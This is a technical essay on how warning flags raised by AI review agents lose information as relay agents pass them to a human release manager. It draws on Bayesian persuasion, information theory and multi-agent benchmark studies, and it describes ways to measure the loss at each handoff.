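# How designed signals degrade across long pipelines of AI agents, and where control can be restored

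## What a designed signal is and who passes it on

A multi-agent pipeline is a sequence of AI models, most of which work from text that another model wrote. A software company might run one before each release. The first model inspects the code and raises a flag if it finds a serious defect. A subagent (a separate model instance that another agent starts for a single task) then writes a report on the finding. A summariser condenses this report and several others into one page, and a reviewing model adds its comments. A release manager reads the page and decides whether to halt the release, without seeing the original flag.

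The person or team at the company who decided when the first model should raise a flag is the designer. A designer is the developer or deployer who decides beforehand what a model should report in which circumstances. The designer does this by setting a signalling rule, which fixes the probability of each message in each state of the world. Here there are two states (the release is defective or sound) and two messages (flag or no flag). A message produced by such a rule is a designed signal if the designer chose the rule for its effect on what the reader believes or does. The subagent, the summariser and the reviewing model are relays, which means that each receives a message and writes the version that the next agent or person reads. Each passage through a relay is a hop, so the flag makes three hops on its way to the manager. The boundary between two stages is an interface, defined by what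 the later stage is allowed to see.

Some existing products work in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that inspects pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Several agents look in parallel for different classes of bug, and a verification step checks their candidates against the behaviour of the code. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts comments with a summary. Approval remains "a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Agents in such systems can pass on only a small part of what they read. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent may explore dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the parent agent, which may summarise that message again in its own answer. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, waits for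 all the results it requested and then returns one consolidated response.

### How a flag moves the reader

The economic theory of designed signals is Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out for one sender and one receiver. The sender picks a signalling rule before anyone knows the state. The receiver knows the rule, reads the message and updates by Bayes' rule:

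P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

The receiver's posterior is the probability she assigns to a state after reading a message. She then takes the action that is best given that posterior.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both start from a 30% probability of guilt, and the judge convicts at 50% or more. With no evidence, she always acquits. With a perfectly revealing investigation, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then turns up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases and raises the probability of guilt to 0.3/0.6 = 50%, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent. She isn't deceived, because she knows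 how the prosecutor built the investigation, and convicting is still a best response to the evidence.

Suppose that 10% of releases in the release pipeline are defective, and that the first model flags 90% of defective releases and 10% of sound ones. The manager halts a release when the updated probability of a defect is at least 30%, which is rational if shipping a defective release is considered about 2.3 times as bad as halting a sound one. Of 1,000 releases, the model flags 90 of the 100 defective ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so half of the 180 flags are correct.

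| Message from the first model | If defective | If sound | Share of all releases | Posterior of a defect | Manager's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% | Halt |
| No flag | 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.2% | Ship |

A manager who read the flag directly would go from 10% to 50%, well past the threshold at which the action changes. The signal works because it moves the posterior past that threshold. A message that raised it only to 25% would contain information but would not change what the manager does.

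The margin between 50% and 30% allows the flag to lose some reliability and still justify a halt. If the first model went on catching 90% of defects, its false alarms could rise from 10% to about 23% of sound releases before a flag stopped being reason enough to halt. The prosecutor has no such margin. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best signal for a sender like him leaves the judge exactly indifferent when she convicts, because if she were any more certain of guilt than she needed to be, he could have produced incriminating evidence more often. If his evidence weakens at all between the laboratory and the courtroom, she acquits. A warning designed to be only just persuasive will likewise fail if it weakens as it is passed on.

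Bayes' rule also limits how often a strong warning can appear. The posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, must average back to the prior (0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2% = 10%), and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction on them. Anthropic reports that 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines get findings. If one in ten of these large pull requests had a defect worth halting for, learning only that there were findings could raise a reader's estimated chance of such a defect from 10% to at most 10/0.84, or about 12%. Any further increase would have to come from the severity label on each finding, so a relay that kept the findings but lost the labels would leave the reader's estimate nearly unchanged.

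### What commitment covers

All this depends on commitment, which in Bayesian persuasion means that the sender fixes the rule before learning the state and cannot distort or conceal the message once it exists. The judge can put the probability of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result because she knows which investigation produced it and that the prosecutor must hand over whatever it shows. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the field, notes that this is more commitment power than other models of communication grant. The same outcomes arise even if the sender can withhold some of what he learns, as long as he publicly chooses how much to find out and whatever he discloses is verifiable.

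Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing cases where something other than the sender enforces the rule. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling subjects.

It is less obvious what would hold a language model to a rule. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) does not use the persuasion framework for language-model advisers because they usually communicate after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a signalling policy that an outsider has verified. It uses the older theory of cheap talk instead, in which a sender can say anything without penalty, whatever it knows. That seems right for a model on its own, but a designer can freeze the model version and its instructions before any release arrives, run the model on old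 releases whose defects have since come to light, and tell the manager the error rates. The 90% and 10% in the example are best understood as measured frequencies of this sort, and they apply only to the extent that future releases resemble the test set.

Even so, the designer has committed only to the first model's rule. To apply Bayes' rule to the page they receive, the manager needs the probability of that page given a defective release and its probability given a sound one. Both depend on the first model and on how the three relays habitually rewrite what they get. In the extreme case where a summariser leaves out every flag, the manager sees a clean page whether the release is defective or sound, so the correct posterior is still 10%. But a manager who takes the clean page for a "no flag" from the first model will put the risk at 1.2%. That manager loses the warning and also gets false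 reassurance from the designer's published error rates. A manager who knew the summariser's habit would also ship, because 10% is below the threshold, but would know that nobody had effectively inspected the release.

Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) model this gap in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*. The sender talks only to the first mediator and commits to a policy for doing so. That mediator observes the policy and chooses its own, possibly to serve its own goals, and so on down the chain to the receiver. Mediators can only garble, which means that their rewriting uses no information about the state beyond the message they received. The model assumes that the receiver knows every policy in the chain, whereas release managers rarely know how a summariser treats borderline findings. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* is closer to their situation. In it, a central bank's report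 follows the official rule only with some probability. Otherwise a leader with a stake in the outcome picks the message, and the firm reading it cannot tell which has happened. If that probability is one, the model becomes ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

The designer would therefore need to control the entire rule that leads from the state of the release to the manager's page. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) formalizes this for pipelines in which every agent works from the same evidence. For the final decision, the whole network is equivalent to a single encoder that gives the probability of each final message for each body of evidence. The paper points out that choosing this encoder is itself a Bayesian persuasion problem. In most pipelines no one has chosen the encoder, and it simply results from running separately written prompts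 one after another.

### Four duties a relay may have

A relay's job may be to repeat, condense, evaluate or decide, so whether a sentence it writes is a fault or good work can depend on which job it has.

A relay that repeats may reword the message, but the next reader should still draw the same conclusion from it with the same confidence. A relay that condenses has to write less than it receives, so it is allowed to drop content, and the designer's concern is whether it drops the flag. A relay that evaluates adds its own judgement, for instance that the finding is mistaken or that the defect is worse than the first model reported. A relay that decides acts on the message by halting the release or by choosing whether to pass the message on.

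Whether a changed message counts as degraded depends on what the relay was supposed to do. Suppose the reviewing model writes that the faulty function appears to be unused, so the defect probably matters little. A reviewer whose job was to repeat the warning has distorted it, whereas one whose job was to evaluate it has done what the company wanted and may well be correct. Ao and colleagues' model does not make this distinction, because it represents planner, worker, critic and reviewer each as a node with a decision rule. That is enough for their theorems but less helpful for interpreting their experiments. In those, the first agent in a chain was told to analyse a multiple-choice question without answering it, and later agents never saw the question. The performance of such a chain is weak evidence about relays that are instructed to repeat a message.

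An evaluation is limited by the evidence the evaluator can examine. The verification step in Anthropic's service checks each candidate bug against the code, so it can add evidence that the first report lacked. A reviewer that sees only the summary has no other evidence to draw on, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, rewriting the summary alone cannot add information about the release.

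In practice, duties also overlap, often unintentionally. The same verification step is meant to filter out false positives, but a candidate that fails the check does not appear among the comments, so the step both evaluates and decides. Condensing can also become deciding. A sample configuration in Anthropic's documentation tells the agents to post at most five minor findings and give only a count of the rest, so the reader does not learn what the others were. Formally, people still make the final decision. Findings neither approve nor block a change, and in training material from Anthropic, the technical lead writes the review policy and sets the threshold for human involvement, while a code owner still has to approve the change. But the code owner makes that decision based on what the earlier stages let through.

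### Reports go up, rules go down

Reports pass from the first model up towards the manager. The designer's rule passes down to the first model, and it can also degrade on the way. When the agent in charge of a pipeline writes the instructions for its subagents, it relays the rule and may change it. For example, the designer's "flag any defect that could lose customer data" may become "review this code for problems". The first model then flags by a different standard, and the 90% and 10% figures no longer describe it.

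Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a mild case. The lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent specify each task's objective, output format, tools and sources to use, and boundaries.

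How likely a rule is to be lost or altered depends on how instructions pass from one agent to the next. In Anthropic's agent software, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation or system prompt, and the parent itself passes down only one string of instructions. A rule that the designer gave only to the parent therefore reaches the subagent only if the parent writes it into that string. The designer can avoid relying on the parent by putting the rule in the subagent's own system prompt or in the project's standing instruction file. With the review service, a team writes its policy in a file called REVIEW.md, and the service pastes the text word for word into the system prompt of every agent in the pipeline, so no agent paraphrases it on the way. However, the service does not follow references to other files, and Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter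 most.

Reports seldom get the same treatment on the way up. A developer who wants a subagent's words to reach the user intact has to instruct the parent agent to preserve them. If the final report contains no flag, a relay may have dropped one, or the first model may never have received the rule that would have made it raise one. The manager can't distinguish these two kinds of damage without the first model's instructions and raw output, which the report doesn't include.

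## Calculating how much of the signal can reach the person

Suppose the designer's rule reached the first model intact, so the model flags 90% of defective releases and 10% of sound ones. The flag still has to pass through the subagent, the summariser and the reviewing model. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much the manager can learn from the final page, however well these relays write. A designer who knows the relays' error rates can also calculate how strongly a flag on that page indicates a defect.

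### Information and garbling

Mutual information measures how much a message reveals about a state on average. If Y is the state of the release and M0 is the first model's message, then

I(Y; M0) = H(Y) − H(Y | M0)

Here H(Y) is the reader's uncertainty before reading, in bits, and H(Y | M0) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. A release with a 10% chance of a defect has 0.469 bits, because guessing "sound" is right 90% of the time. Reading the first model's message leaves 0.258 bits on average, so the message carries 0.211 bits, or 45% of the initial uncertainty.

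If M1 is a relay's version of M0, the relay garbles the message when P(M1 | M0, Y) = P(M1 | M0), a Markov condition usually written Y → M0 → M1. This means that once M0 is known, also knowing Y, whether the release is defective, would not help predict what the relay will write. The relay may choose its words at random, and it may use anything it learned about software in training, since that knowledge is the same for every release. But the condition fails if the relay sees something else that varies with the state of this release, such as the code, a test log or the name of a contributor whose work is often faulty.

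Written out, the data-processing inequality for such a relay is

I(Y; M1) ≤ I(Y; M0)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split the information that both versions together carry about the release:

I(Y; M0) + I(Y; M1 | M0) = I(Y; M1) + I(Y; M0 | M1)

The second term on the left is what the relay's version adds for someone who already has the original, and it is zero under garbling. The last term is what the original would still add for someone who has read only the relay's version, and it can't be negative. The relay therefore loses exactly I(Y; M0 | M1).

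If a summariser reverses one message in ten, it omits 10% of the flags it receives and adds a flag to 10% of the clean reports, perhaps because it mixes up findings from different releases. Its page then carries 0.122 bits, or 58% of the information the summariser received. No later relay that receives only this page can recover the rest.

### Better for every reader

Bits measure the signal on average, but a reader making a decision may care about the risk that a flag or a clean page implies. If a summariser deletes 20% of flags and never invents any, a flag still means a 50% risk and a clean page means a 3.3% risk. With the flipping summariser, the figures are 33.6% and 2.4%.

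A wrongly halted release counts as a loss of 1 and a shipped defect as a loss of 7/3, the ratio behind the 30% threshold. With no message, the manager ships everything and the loss over 1,000 releases is 233. Reading the first model directly reduces the loss to 113. The loss is 137 with the deleting summariser and 204 with the flipping one, so the manager should prefer deletion. But a test team that runs a low-effort extra check whenever the risk is at least 3% would prefer flipping, because a clean page then lets it skip the check. With the deleting summariser, the risk stays above 3% even when the page is clean, so the team would check every release and gain nothing from the page.

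The statistician David Blackwell found when such disagreements can't arise. In Blackwell's ordering, one signal is at least as informative as another if the second is a garbling of the first, and he proved that this holds exactly when every reader, whatever their costs, can do at least as well with the first. Ao and colleagues use both directions of the theorem. Garbling a signal never lowers the best achievable loss, and a signal that is not a garbling of its rival is strictly better for some decision. Neither summariser's page is a garbling of the other's, so nobody can rank them without knowing the reader. Both are garblings of the original flag, which every reader should prefer to either page.

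The ordering also applies to the format of a message. A page that carries the original flag in its own field beside the summary is at least as good as the summary alone, because a reader can ignore the field. A longer summary is not guaranteed to be as good as a shorter one, because it may leave out something the shorter one contained.

### One reader with all the evidence

Ao and colleagues extend the argument from one relay to any finite network of agents without loops. Evidence E enters from outside, partly as material that all agents share and partly as things that single agents observe, such as the output of a tool. The agents exchange messages, possibly with some randomness, and the last one takes an action. Let V(E) be the Bayes risk, meaning the lowest expected loss that any decision rule could achieve with E. Their Proposition 6 is that, for every bounded loss,

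expected loss of the network ≥ V(E)

The proof traces the final action back through the network. That action depends only on E and on random choices that are independent of the state once E is fixed, so it is a garbling of E. A single Bayesian decision maker who held all of E could imitate the network exactly and would also have other options.

In the release pipeline, if the relays see only the first model's message, no arrangement of them can bring the manager's losses below 113 per 1,000 releases. If they also read the code, E includes the code and the limit is lower, though nobody could calculate it.

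Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove a result similar to the proposition for central decision makers and call it a sanity check. The ideal reader in the proposition may not exist, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. If the window holds W tokens (word fragments) and each report has m tokens, the model can read at most W/m reports. A window of 200,000 tokens has room for 100 reports of 2,000 tokens, so with 300 reports something has to condense them. The designer may well need the summariser, but it adds no evidence and can help only by making the existing evidence easier to use.

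A single warning, however, needs very little space. The manager has only two actions, so one bit giving the best recommendation on the evidence would be enough to reach the Bayes risk for that decision, and even a very short page has room for it. The warning gets lost because no one has made the relays preserve that bit. A test team with a different threshold would need a different bit, or the probability itself.

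In their Theorem 8, Ao and colleagues measure how far a message falls short of the ideal. The reader now reports a probability for each state and incurs a penalty under a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which reporting one's true posterior gives the lowest average penalty. Let H be the fuller information and M the message made from it, with posteriors π_H and π_M. Then

V(M) − V(H) = E[D(π_H, π_M)]

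where D is the extra penalty for reporting π_M when the fuller information supported π_H. The cost of communication is thus the average distortion of the posterior. Under the Brier score, D is the squared distance between the two posteriors. Under the logarithmic score, the average of D is I(Y; H | M), the same quantity that appeared as the relay's loss in the proof above.

The flipping summariser loses information only by mixing cases that justified different beliefs. Of 1,000 releases, 244 now arrive with a flag. The first model flagged 162 of these, which justified a posterior of 50%. The other 82 began as clean reports, which justified 1.2%. The manager cannot tell the two groups apart, so the correct posterior is their weighted average, 33.6%. A relay can reword a message or cut it to a tenth of its length without any loss if it never mixes such cases. Ao and colleagues therefore argue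 against judging a system by its number of stages or the length of its transcripts.

Under the logarithmic score, the losses of successive hops add up. For a chain Y → M0 → M1 → … → ML,

V(ML) − V(M0) = I(Y; M0 | M1) + I(Y; M1 | M2) + … + I(Y; M(L−1) | ML)

No term is negative. If all three relays in the release pipeline flip 10% of messages, the hops destroy 42%, 23% and 13% of the information in the original message, and 22% reaches the manager. The relays are identical, but the subagent appears to do three times as much damage as the reviewing model, only because it receives more information. This makes bits lost a poor way to compare relays at different positions in a chain.

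They are also a poor guide to when the warning stops working. The first hop destroys the most information but leaves the posterior after a flag at 33.6%, above the manager's threshold. The second destroys about half as much but lowers the posterior to 25.6%, below the threshold, so the manager ships.

### What the inequality leaves open

The data-processing inequality gives a direction and no rate. A relay that loses nothing satisfies it, and so does one that loses everything.

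A relay can reword a message without losing information, as long as the new version supports the same posterior as the old. Even a relay that turned every flag into a clean report and every clean report into a flag would preserve all the information, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it, but a reader who didn't know would halt the wrong releases. Similarly, a relay that lowers every severity grade by one step loses no information if the grades stay distinct. This is drift, meaning content that changes in a consistent direction, whereas loss is content that disappears. Mutual information measures only loss, so a pipeline can score perfectly on it and still mislead the manager.

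The inequality also no longer caps the relay's output at what it received once an exogenous signal enters the chain. This is new evidence that arrives partway along, such as the result of a test that the reviewing model runs on the code. Ao and colleagues have a corollary on when such a check helps. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) covers the opposite case, proving that if the agents' separate evidence, taken together, adds nothing to what they all share, no exchange of messages can add anything either. Evidence that is uninformative in parts can still be informative as a whole. In the paper's example, three fair coins are tossed and the answer depends on whether the number of heads is odd. One or two of the results reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. A summariser that judged each result separately could therefore discard all three.

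Finally, a later stage may be shown the original source beside the message it received, which is called re-grounding. If the summariser reads the first model's message as well as the subagent's report, its page is no longer a garbling of the report, and it can recover what the subagent left out. The first model's message still limits how much of the signal can reach the person, but losses need not build up from hop to hop.

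*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) suggests how much visibility can matter. In the chains it studies, each agent leaves a note for the next, and the agents need several turns to work out a hidden rule. Early agents left out important observations because they didn't yet know they mattered. When agents wrote each note from the full record rather than from the previous note alone, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. The notes were still limited to 300 characters, so most of that loss came from repeated rewriting rather than from the length limit.

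### Readers who cannot use everything they receive

These results all assume a reader who makes the best possible use of every word. A manager with ten minutes may learn more from a one-page summary than from the 40-page log itself. The summary contains no more information about the release than the log does, but the manager can use more of what it contains.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes this precise for language models. Let C be the full context and M a message made from it. A reader who has C can always produce M and then decide as a reader of M would, so the lowest possible error rate with C is no higher than with M. But a model may use a long or noisy context poorly and in effect work with a degraded version of it. The inequality implies that neither M nor the degraded version can beat C, but it does not rank them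 against each other, so a model may do better with a good summary than with the full context.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a sum. It measures an agent's performance by log-loss, the negative logarithm of its chance of success, and assumes that this can get worse as the context grows. Rearranging its definition of the handoff tax gives

log-loss from the summary − log-loss from the full workspace = handoff tax − saving from the shorter context

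A summary helps when the reader gains more from the shorter text than it loses from the missing information. The Bayesian reader in Ao and colleagues' theorem gains nothing from a shorter text, because extra text never makes such a reader perform worse. The paper's formula is a definition, so someone still has to measure the gain and the loss for a given agent and task.

Tran and Kiela tested whether splitting work among agents helps when every system has the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. They used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the sequential system, a planner divides the question into steps, a worker carries out each step with a share of the budget, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate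 system, two agents answer and criticise each other, and then a judge decides the final answer. Average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set was as follows.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
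| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela found that neither approach produced useful reasoning at 100 tokens. From 1,000 tokens upwards, the single agent led the Sequential system by three to four points, but its lead over debate nearly vanished at the largest budgets. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% with the standard single agent on the harder question set with a budget of 5,000 tokens.

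The budgets were caps, and the systems used different amounts of them. With Qwen3 on one question set and a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used 1,307 on average, the Sequential system 1,808 and debate 4,061. This makes the single agent look even more efficient, but the comparison is not strictly one of equal effort. Gemini's true usage is uncertain because Google's interface reported far more tokens than the visible reasoning could account for.

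More importantly, the comparison is weak evidence about garbling. Every worker in the Sequential system saw the original question, the plan and all earlier outputs, and the aggregator saw the question too. No stage had to rely on a relayed version of the task, so the data-processing inequality cannot explain the gap. Tran and Kiela's error analysis suggests other causes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, they found 124 questions that only the single agent got right. In 23 of them, the Sequential system had reached the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. In most of the others, it had strayed from the question. The single agent also left out correct answers it had reached, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the Sequential system got right.

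They also tested how degraded the context must be before the result reverses, using Qwen3 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent led by 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the Sequential system led by 22.5% to 20.0%. It had a smaller lead when 70% of the text was masked, but the single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest levels of deletion and of distracting sentences. According to the appendix, they corrupted the model's own reasoning text and left the question intact. The experiment therefore shows that a sequence of agents can recover better from scrambled notes, but not that a summary helps a reader facing too much source material. The argument that a summary could help is valid, but this experiment gives it only narrow support.

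Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a related point about his own theorem. Real models improve with additional computation on the same evidence, and exchanging messages is one way to use that computation, so theory alone can't determine whether debate beats a single model with the same resources. In his audit of nine published studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-model baselines that drew several samples or had a matched budget. Those studies mostly measure how well systems answer questions, and do not measure whether a warning survives.

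### How fast the signal fades

To get a rate, the designer needs to know something about the relay. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey results that replace "no more than" with a definite fraction. A relay's contraction coefficient is the largest share of information that can survive it, whatever the state and however the sender encodes it:

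η = sup I(Y; M1) / I(Y; M0)

For a binary signal that a relay flips with probability p, the coefficient η is (1 − 2p)². With 10% flips, at most 64% of the information survives each hop, and at most 26% survives three. The release pipeline keeps slightly less, 22%, because the coefficient describes the most favourable case. With 1% flips, the coefficient is 0.96, and the bound stays above one half for 17 hops. Small improvements to a relay can therefore make a large difference in a long chain. The coefficient is also 1 when p is 100%, because a relay that reverses every signal loses no information.

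Polyanskiy and Wu also explain when steady decay is unavoidable. A relay's coefficient is below 1 whenever it cannot convey any distinction without some risk of confusion. If the coefficients of all the relays in a chain stay below some fixed value less than 1, the information shrinks at least geometrically, and a long enough chain leaves almost nothing. This does not apply to a field that software copies without error, because every relay then preserves at least the difference between a flag and no flag.

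Liu and colleagues describe the same decay in terms of accuracy. They define the bias of a yes-or-no signal as twice its accuracy minus one, so guessing has a bias of 0 and a perfect signal has a bias of 1. Their Proposition 8 states that if each hop flips the signal with probability p and no new evidence enters,

bias after L hops = (1 − 2p)^L × initial bias

The first model correctly classifies 90% of defective releases and 90% of sound ones, which is a bias of 0.8. Each hop that flips 10% of the verdicts multiplies this bias by 0.8. After three hops the bias is 0.41, and the page is correct about 70% of the time. Since 90% of releases are sound, a pipeline that never flagged anything would be correct for 90% of them, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a warning still works. In Liu and colleagues' model, fidelity rises with message length, but longer messages use more tokens and context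 space. They also study trees in which voting at each level can offset the decay.

When the message is a number, such as a severity score, they add up errors instead. If each hop introduces an independent distortion with variance σ² and an average of zero, then

mean squared error after L hops = initial error + Lσ²

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1 and each hop adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After five hops, the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.22, because random errors partly cancel. If each hop instead lowered the score by 0.1, the errors would add up, leaving the score 0.5 too low. The formula leaves out this kind of drift.

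These rates assume that each relay errs independently, but relays built on the same model may all misread the same unclear sentence. They may also stop making errors once the message has settled into a short standard form. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in synthetic simulations and compared them with other researchers' results, but did not run chains of language models themselves. In Ao and colleagues' relay experiments, accuracy did not fall by a constant factor from stage to stage. The formulas are best used for planning, with error rates measured on the actual relays.

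### The release flag over several hops

If each hop has a 10% chance of flipping the signal, then after n hops a defective release reaches the manager with a flag with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8^n, and a sound one with probability 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8^n. If each hop instead has a 20% chance of deleting a flag and never invents one, the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.8^n and 0.1 × 0.8^n. The table shows the risks that Bayes' rule gives for a manager who knows how the relays behave.

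| Hops | Flips: risk after a flag | Flips: risk after a clean page | Deletions: risk after a flag | Deletions: risk after a clean page | Deletions: defects that arrive flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.2% | 50% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 2.4% | 50% | 3.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 3.5% | 50% | 4.8% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 4.4% | 50% | 5.9% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 6.1% | 50% | 7.5% | 29.5% |

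With flips, the manager stops acting on flags at the second hop, one hop before the pipeline ends. The decline is steep because most releases are sound, so flipping 10% of the clean reports creates many false flags, which soon outnumber the real ones.

Improving the first model hardly helps. If it never made a mistake, a flag would mean a 50% risk after one hop, 33.6% after two and 25.6% after three. These are the original model's figures shifted by one hop, because its 10% error rate has the same effect as one more relay. Even with a perfect first model, the manager would still ship every release. Better relays would solve the problem, but for a flag from the original model to mean a risk above 30% after three hops, each relay would have to flip fewer than about 4.9% of messages. With five relays, the limit would be about 3%.

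A manager who doesn't know about the flips is even worse off. If they still treat every flag as a 50% risk after three hops, they halt 336 releases in 1,000, of which 266 are sound. Their total loss is 335, compared with 233 without any review. The data-processing inequality's guarantee that more information does no harm applies only to a reader who interprets the information correctly.

The relays delete the same share of flags from defective and sound releases, so half of the flags that arrive are still correct and the manager is right to halt. (If a summariser mostly dropped weaker findings, and those were more often false alarms, more than 50% of arriving flags would be correct.) The harm comes from the lost flags, because after five hops only 29.5% of defective releases reach the manager with a flag. A release that arrives without one has a 7.5% chance of being defective, compared with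 1.2% if the first model had not flagged it. Because 7.5% is still well below the 30% threshold for halting, even a manager who knows about the deletions ships about 70 of every 100 defective releases.

After five deleting hops, the page carries less than half as many bits as it does after a single flipping hop (0.049 against 0.122), but it saves the manager more loss (39 units per 1,000 releases against 29).

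To predict what the manager will see, the designer has to measure separately how often each relay drops a flag and how often it adds one to a clean report. A single retention rate would not distinguish the two kinds of relay, because both multiply the gap between the flag rates for defective and sound releases by 0.8 per hop. After five hops, that gap is 26 percentage points in either case.

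## Measuring what each handoff loses

To measure how often relays drop or add flags, the designer has to send cases with known answers through the pipeline and check what each stage passes on.

### The test, step by step

The designer first plants cases whose true state they already know. For the release pipeline, these can be the old releases used to measure the first model's error rates, or sound releases into which an engineer has inserted a defect. To test the relays alone, the designer can write the first model's messages by hand, half with a flag and half without. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, similarly built each test brief from a template filled with twelve invented facts, such as a ticket's owner or a deadline in days, and used a program to check that all twelve appeared word for word in the starting text. Because the facts were invented, no model could supply a missing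 one from its training.

Next, the pipeline has to save the message at every interface, both as sent and as received, because ordinary software can change it in between. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an evaluation of 720 runs in which the software around the agents kept only the beginning of long results. It shortened 34% of the results and broke every one it shortened. A designer who had saved only the sent versions would probably have blamed the next model.

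A grader then reads each saved message and reports whether it contains a flag. The grader should be the same model with the same question at every hop, and it shouldn't be one of the relay models, because a model may find its own phrasing easier to interpret than other readers do. Zeng's grader saw only the message, could answer UNKNOWN, and gave short answers that a program compared with the planted facts. Zeng used the same grader for strong and weak relays, but the strong relay was the same model as the grader, which Zeng acknowledges as a limitation.

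The grader needs to be tested on the starting messages, before any relay has rewritten them. Zeng did not do this, so some of the apparent loss at the first hop could be grading error. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false numbers in a four-stage pipeline that writes financial reports. Their matching program found only 96.8% of them at the first stage, because it couldn't match the rest when the text used different units (71200 against $71.2B, for example).

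The designer can now tabulate the true state against the recovered state at each hop. These invented results are for 100 starting messages with a flag and 100 without.

| Message graded | With flag: flag found | With flag: none found | With flag: unclear | Without flag: flag found | Without flag: none found | Without flag: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's message | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
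| Subagent's report | 97 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Summariser's page | 76 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 97 | 1 |
| Reviewed page | 78 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 97 | 1 |

Most of the loss happens at the summariser. The reviewed pages seem to contain two more correct flags than the summaries, although the reviewing model saw only the summaries. Either the grader overlooked two flags in the summaries, or the reviewer added two that happened to be right. Singh and Pawar's results contain a similar anomaly. Their program detected 65.0% of the planted errors after the third stage and 67.1% after the fourth, where the agent had no source documents. Following each case from one handoff to the next, as well as comparing totals, helps to find such grading errors.

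The grader should also distinguish a message that has disappeared from one that is hard to recognise. Singh and Pawar count 23.7% of the planted errors as having survived undetected in the final output because neither of their two detection methods found them there. But when they ran the pipeline on a different model and searched directly for the false values, only 60.7% were still in the final report, so some of the errors they count as undetected may have dropped out.

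Finally, the designer has to find out whether the page changes its readers' decisions. Managers could read the final pages in random order and choose to halt or ship each release. If the grader finds a flag on 78 pages and the managers halt only 50 of those releases, 28 warnings arrived but had no effect. A second group of managers should read the first model's messages directly. If they also ignore about a third of the flags, the relays are probably not the cause.

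*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) makes this comparison with language models as readers. In one task, the reader had to look up one entry in a complete table of 1,024 entries written in a compact code. It got 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when allowed eight times as much reasoning, and also when another agent sent only the entry it needed. The full table contained everything necessary, so the three errors came from reading it. But three errors could be chance, and a model's trouble with a coded table is weak evidence about a manager with too little time.

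### Matching words, answering questions and counting correct decisions

The easiest measure to run is a verbatim match, in which a program checks whether the original words still appear. It counts a paraphrase as a loss. When messages written as lines of keys and values passed through six hops of Zeng's strong relay, the grader recovered 8.3 percentage points more facts than the verbatim match did. With a weak relay, the match overcounted in three of the five message formats, where the grader recovered 3 to 5 points fewer facts, probably because names and numbers survived but their roles got mixed up. Similarly, a search for "critical defect" would succeed on a page that reads "no critical defect found".

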